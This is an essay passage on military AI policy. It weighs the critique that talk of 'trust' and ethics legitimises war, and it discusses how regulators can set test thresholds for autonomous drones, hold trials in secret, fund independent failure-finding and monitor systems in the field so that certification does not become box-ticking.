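*Trusting technology to wage war* makes a more basic criticism, building on Maja Zehfuss's argument that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war and even increased its violence, because people treat ethics as separate from politics. On this view, talk of trust has a similar effect, because officials who see their task as making machines trustworthy no longer have to discuss whom armed forces will use them against, or for what purposes. The documents offer some support for this. An American navy strategy describes ethics as "a critical enabler" of competitive advantage, and the British AI strategy aims to ensure that questions of ethics and trust do not "impede" legitimate development. Documents from all three countries also contrast their own standards with those of less scrupulous adversaries.

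For example, an army invading its neighbour could use a drone that met every rule in the table above, and the drone's accuracy would help the invasion.

One reply is that other institutions are responsible for these questions. Parliaments and the UN Charter govern whether a state may go to war, and a test engineer who rejected a detector because she opposed the war would be exceeding her job. International law makes the same division, since the rules on conducting a war bind both sides whoever started it. The reply is sound as long as those institutions do their part. If a legislature funds "trusted" drones without asking where they will fly, this division of labour has failed in the way the critics describe. Regulators can help by stating the purpose and the intended opponents in the approval, so that legislators with access to it have something specific to question.

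It is also hard to prove that the word "trust" causes the damage. Its frequency in official documents shows that officials care about trust, but they might have discussed the purposes of war just as little without the word. Demands for trustworthiness can also obstruct adoption, as they did when Anthropic refused. But that case partly supports the critics. An objection based on reliability disappears once the models improve, and the company offered to help improve them. More accurate models would not remove its objection to mass domestic surveillance, which is about the people the government would use the models on.

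### Whether pass marks lead to box-ticking

Testers often worry that a fixed threshold becomes the goal. If the drone must score 90 per cent to pass, its maker will train it for the test sites, and the army may stop looking for faults once it is certified. The Nimrod's safety case was a similar paperwork exercise.

The Pentagon currently relies on performance in the field to judge autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, a drive to adopt these systems faster. Its signatories, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which ones survive. A real enemy is harder to prepare for than a test range, but combat results arrive after soldiers and civilians have been harmed by the errors.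 They are also biased, because a unit is more likely to notice and report a destroyed tank than a wrecked tractor. Exercises are better evidence if somebody other than the seller designs them.

A regulator can also make thresholds harder to exploit. Testers can keep their sites and objects secret and change them each time. The regulator can treat the pass mark as a minimum and pay a separate team to find failures that the trials missed. The regulator can then check the trials by monitoring systems in use. If a drone scored 95 per cent in trials but gets only 80 per cent of its reports right in the field, the regulator should suspend the drone and change the trials.

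Omitting numerical thresholds is riskier than setting them, because a senior official under time pressure can then decide what counts as "sufficient" testing. A junior tester who can point to a number is in a stronger position to say no, and critics can dispute the number openly. Some duties can't sensibly be expressed as a number, though, such as ensuring an appropriate level of human judgement in an attack. For those duties, the regulator needs a written argument and an independent reviewer with the authority to reject it.
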